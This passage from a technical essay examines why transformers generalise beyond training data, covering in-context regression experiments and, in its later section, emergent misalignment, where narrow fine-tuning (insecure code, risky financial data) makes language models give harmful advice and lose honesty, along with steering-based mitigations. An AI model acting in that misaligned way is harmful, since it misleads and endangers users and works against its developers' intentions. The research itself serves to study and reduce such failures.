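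Architecture and training led the transformer to a function that differs from the Bayesian rule but has nearly the same loss on the training distribution. If training simply found the function with the lowest expected loss, the transformer would have stayed with the Bayesian rule however long the list was, and the result would have counted against the account.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the support of the training task distribution. Each task was a vector w of length 1 in ten dimensions, and the training tasks filled a cap on the sphere of all such vectors, extending to an angle φ from a fixed centre. When φ was less than about 120°, the trained transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. When φ was larger, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite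 the centre.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94 percent of the possible tasks, so the transformer had to extend its procedure to only the remaining 6 percent. In three dimensions, the same cap contains 75 percent, and the change still came near 120°, so the angle does not depend simply on the share of tasks left out. The number of layers did not affect the angle either, and Goddard and colleagues have no theory that predicts it.

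Comparing two rules shows why the data leave this choice open. Least squares works for any w, while a second rule also uses the fact that w lies in the cap. Without noise, both are exact once the prompt contains ten examples, so the second rule is better only on shorter prompts. Its advantage shrinks as the cap widens, so using it lowers the loss by less. Transformers trained on narrow caps did beat least squares on short prompts, but they failed when w lay outside the cap.

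With noise in the outputs, the change came at about 135°. Normally distributed noise gives every possible prompt some probability, so the training support includes all prompts, and in principle the population loss determines the function everywhere. Its minimiser is the Bayesian rule, which fails outside the cap because it averages only over tasks inside. The transformers that succeeded there had therefore not reached this minimiser. Fifty examples from the task opposite the centre typically fit that task much better than any task in a cap of 135°, so training would almost never produce such a prompt, and its being inside the support had no practical effect.

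These experiments confirm that the training loss does not determine what a model does where data are missing or extremely rare. They also show that transformers can succeed there, despite their erratic predictions for sums of lines and waves. But Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to all their training tasks. Such training data leave some directions out completely, whereas a cap contains variation in every direction. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems was brittle when the distribution of targets changed, unlike gradient descent.

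Later work broadly confirms the effect of task diversity and begins to explain it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in several settings, including a task about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports two thresholds of task diversity. The first arises because memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general procedure forms at much the same pace. This agrees with the effect of density on learning speed, since spreading a fixed number of prompts over more tasks leaves fewer for each. The second probably arises because a network can store only a limited number of separate tasks.

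More tasks do not always help. In their simplified model, Letey and colleagues derived the error for any combination of training and test tasks whose weights follow normal distributions. The simplest relative of their measure of mismatch is

Tr(C_test · C_train⁻¹),

where the two matrices describe how much the weights vary in each direction. It is large when the test tasks vary in directions where the training tasks hardly do, much like the trace that governed sample size for the quadratic model. If the mismatch is bad enough, adding training tasks can raise the test error. Letey and colleagues also report that their measure predicts the performance of ordinary nonlinear transformers, which is a real test, because the formula could have failed there.

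How much accuracy a model loses when trained on more diverse tasks also depends on the type of model. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared a model that can learn new features with one that has a fixed kernel, using 1.2 million prompts in total. Raising the number of tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new ones for both models. The fixed-kernel model became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature-learning model mainly improved on new ones.

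### Narrow fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it act against the intentions of its developers or users on unrelated tasks, for example by giving harmful advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

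*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. On a separate test of honesty, the model's score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

The fine-tuning loss measures the model's answers only on the financial prompts, so it neither requires nor forbids changes in its answers to other questions. The learning operator can still change those answers, because training on a financial prompt x′ also changes the output for an unrelated question x unless the kernel K(x, x′) is zero. Some change is almost unavoidable in a network that uses the same weights for every text.

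This explanation is incomplete because the same equation would hold if fine-tuning had left the other answers nearly unchanged, turned them into nonsense or made the model more cautious. Saying that the weights are shared only restates the result unless one can also predict before fine-tuning which answers will change and how.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations, or internal signals, that the evaluation questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after it. The prediction could have failed, so its success is evidence that the structure of the original model shapes how misalignment spreads. It does not single out K as the cause, because activations also reflect a question's topic and wording.

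Fine-tuning also shifted activations for training prompts and evaluation questions in overlapping directions, with moderate to high similarity. Coupling through shared weights would produce this overlap, but so would any change that affected all prompts alike, whether or not it caused misalignment.

In a third experiment, they varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples. The loss cannot rule out such models, since it does not measure answers outside the narrow data. The failure to find them therefore suggests that the training process favours less aligned models, at least under the schedules they tried.

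The Llama study also took a direction associated with honesty from the original model's activations and added it to those of the fine-tuned model. Two versions of this method reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to 24.2 and 20.8 percent, and raised the honesty score above that of the original model. Since the original direction still affected the fine-tuned model's answers, fine-tuning had apparently left that part of the model's internal organisation in place. Many different answers may depend on a few such directions, in which case a small dataset that moves the model along one of them would change all the answers that depend on it.

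A stricter test would be to compute K between the financial prompts and a wide range of other questions before fine-tuning, then use it to predict how each answer will change. If the predictions were right for several narrow datasets, including harmless ones, shared weights would explain the effect. If they were wrong, the explanation would also have to include how K changes during fine-tuning.
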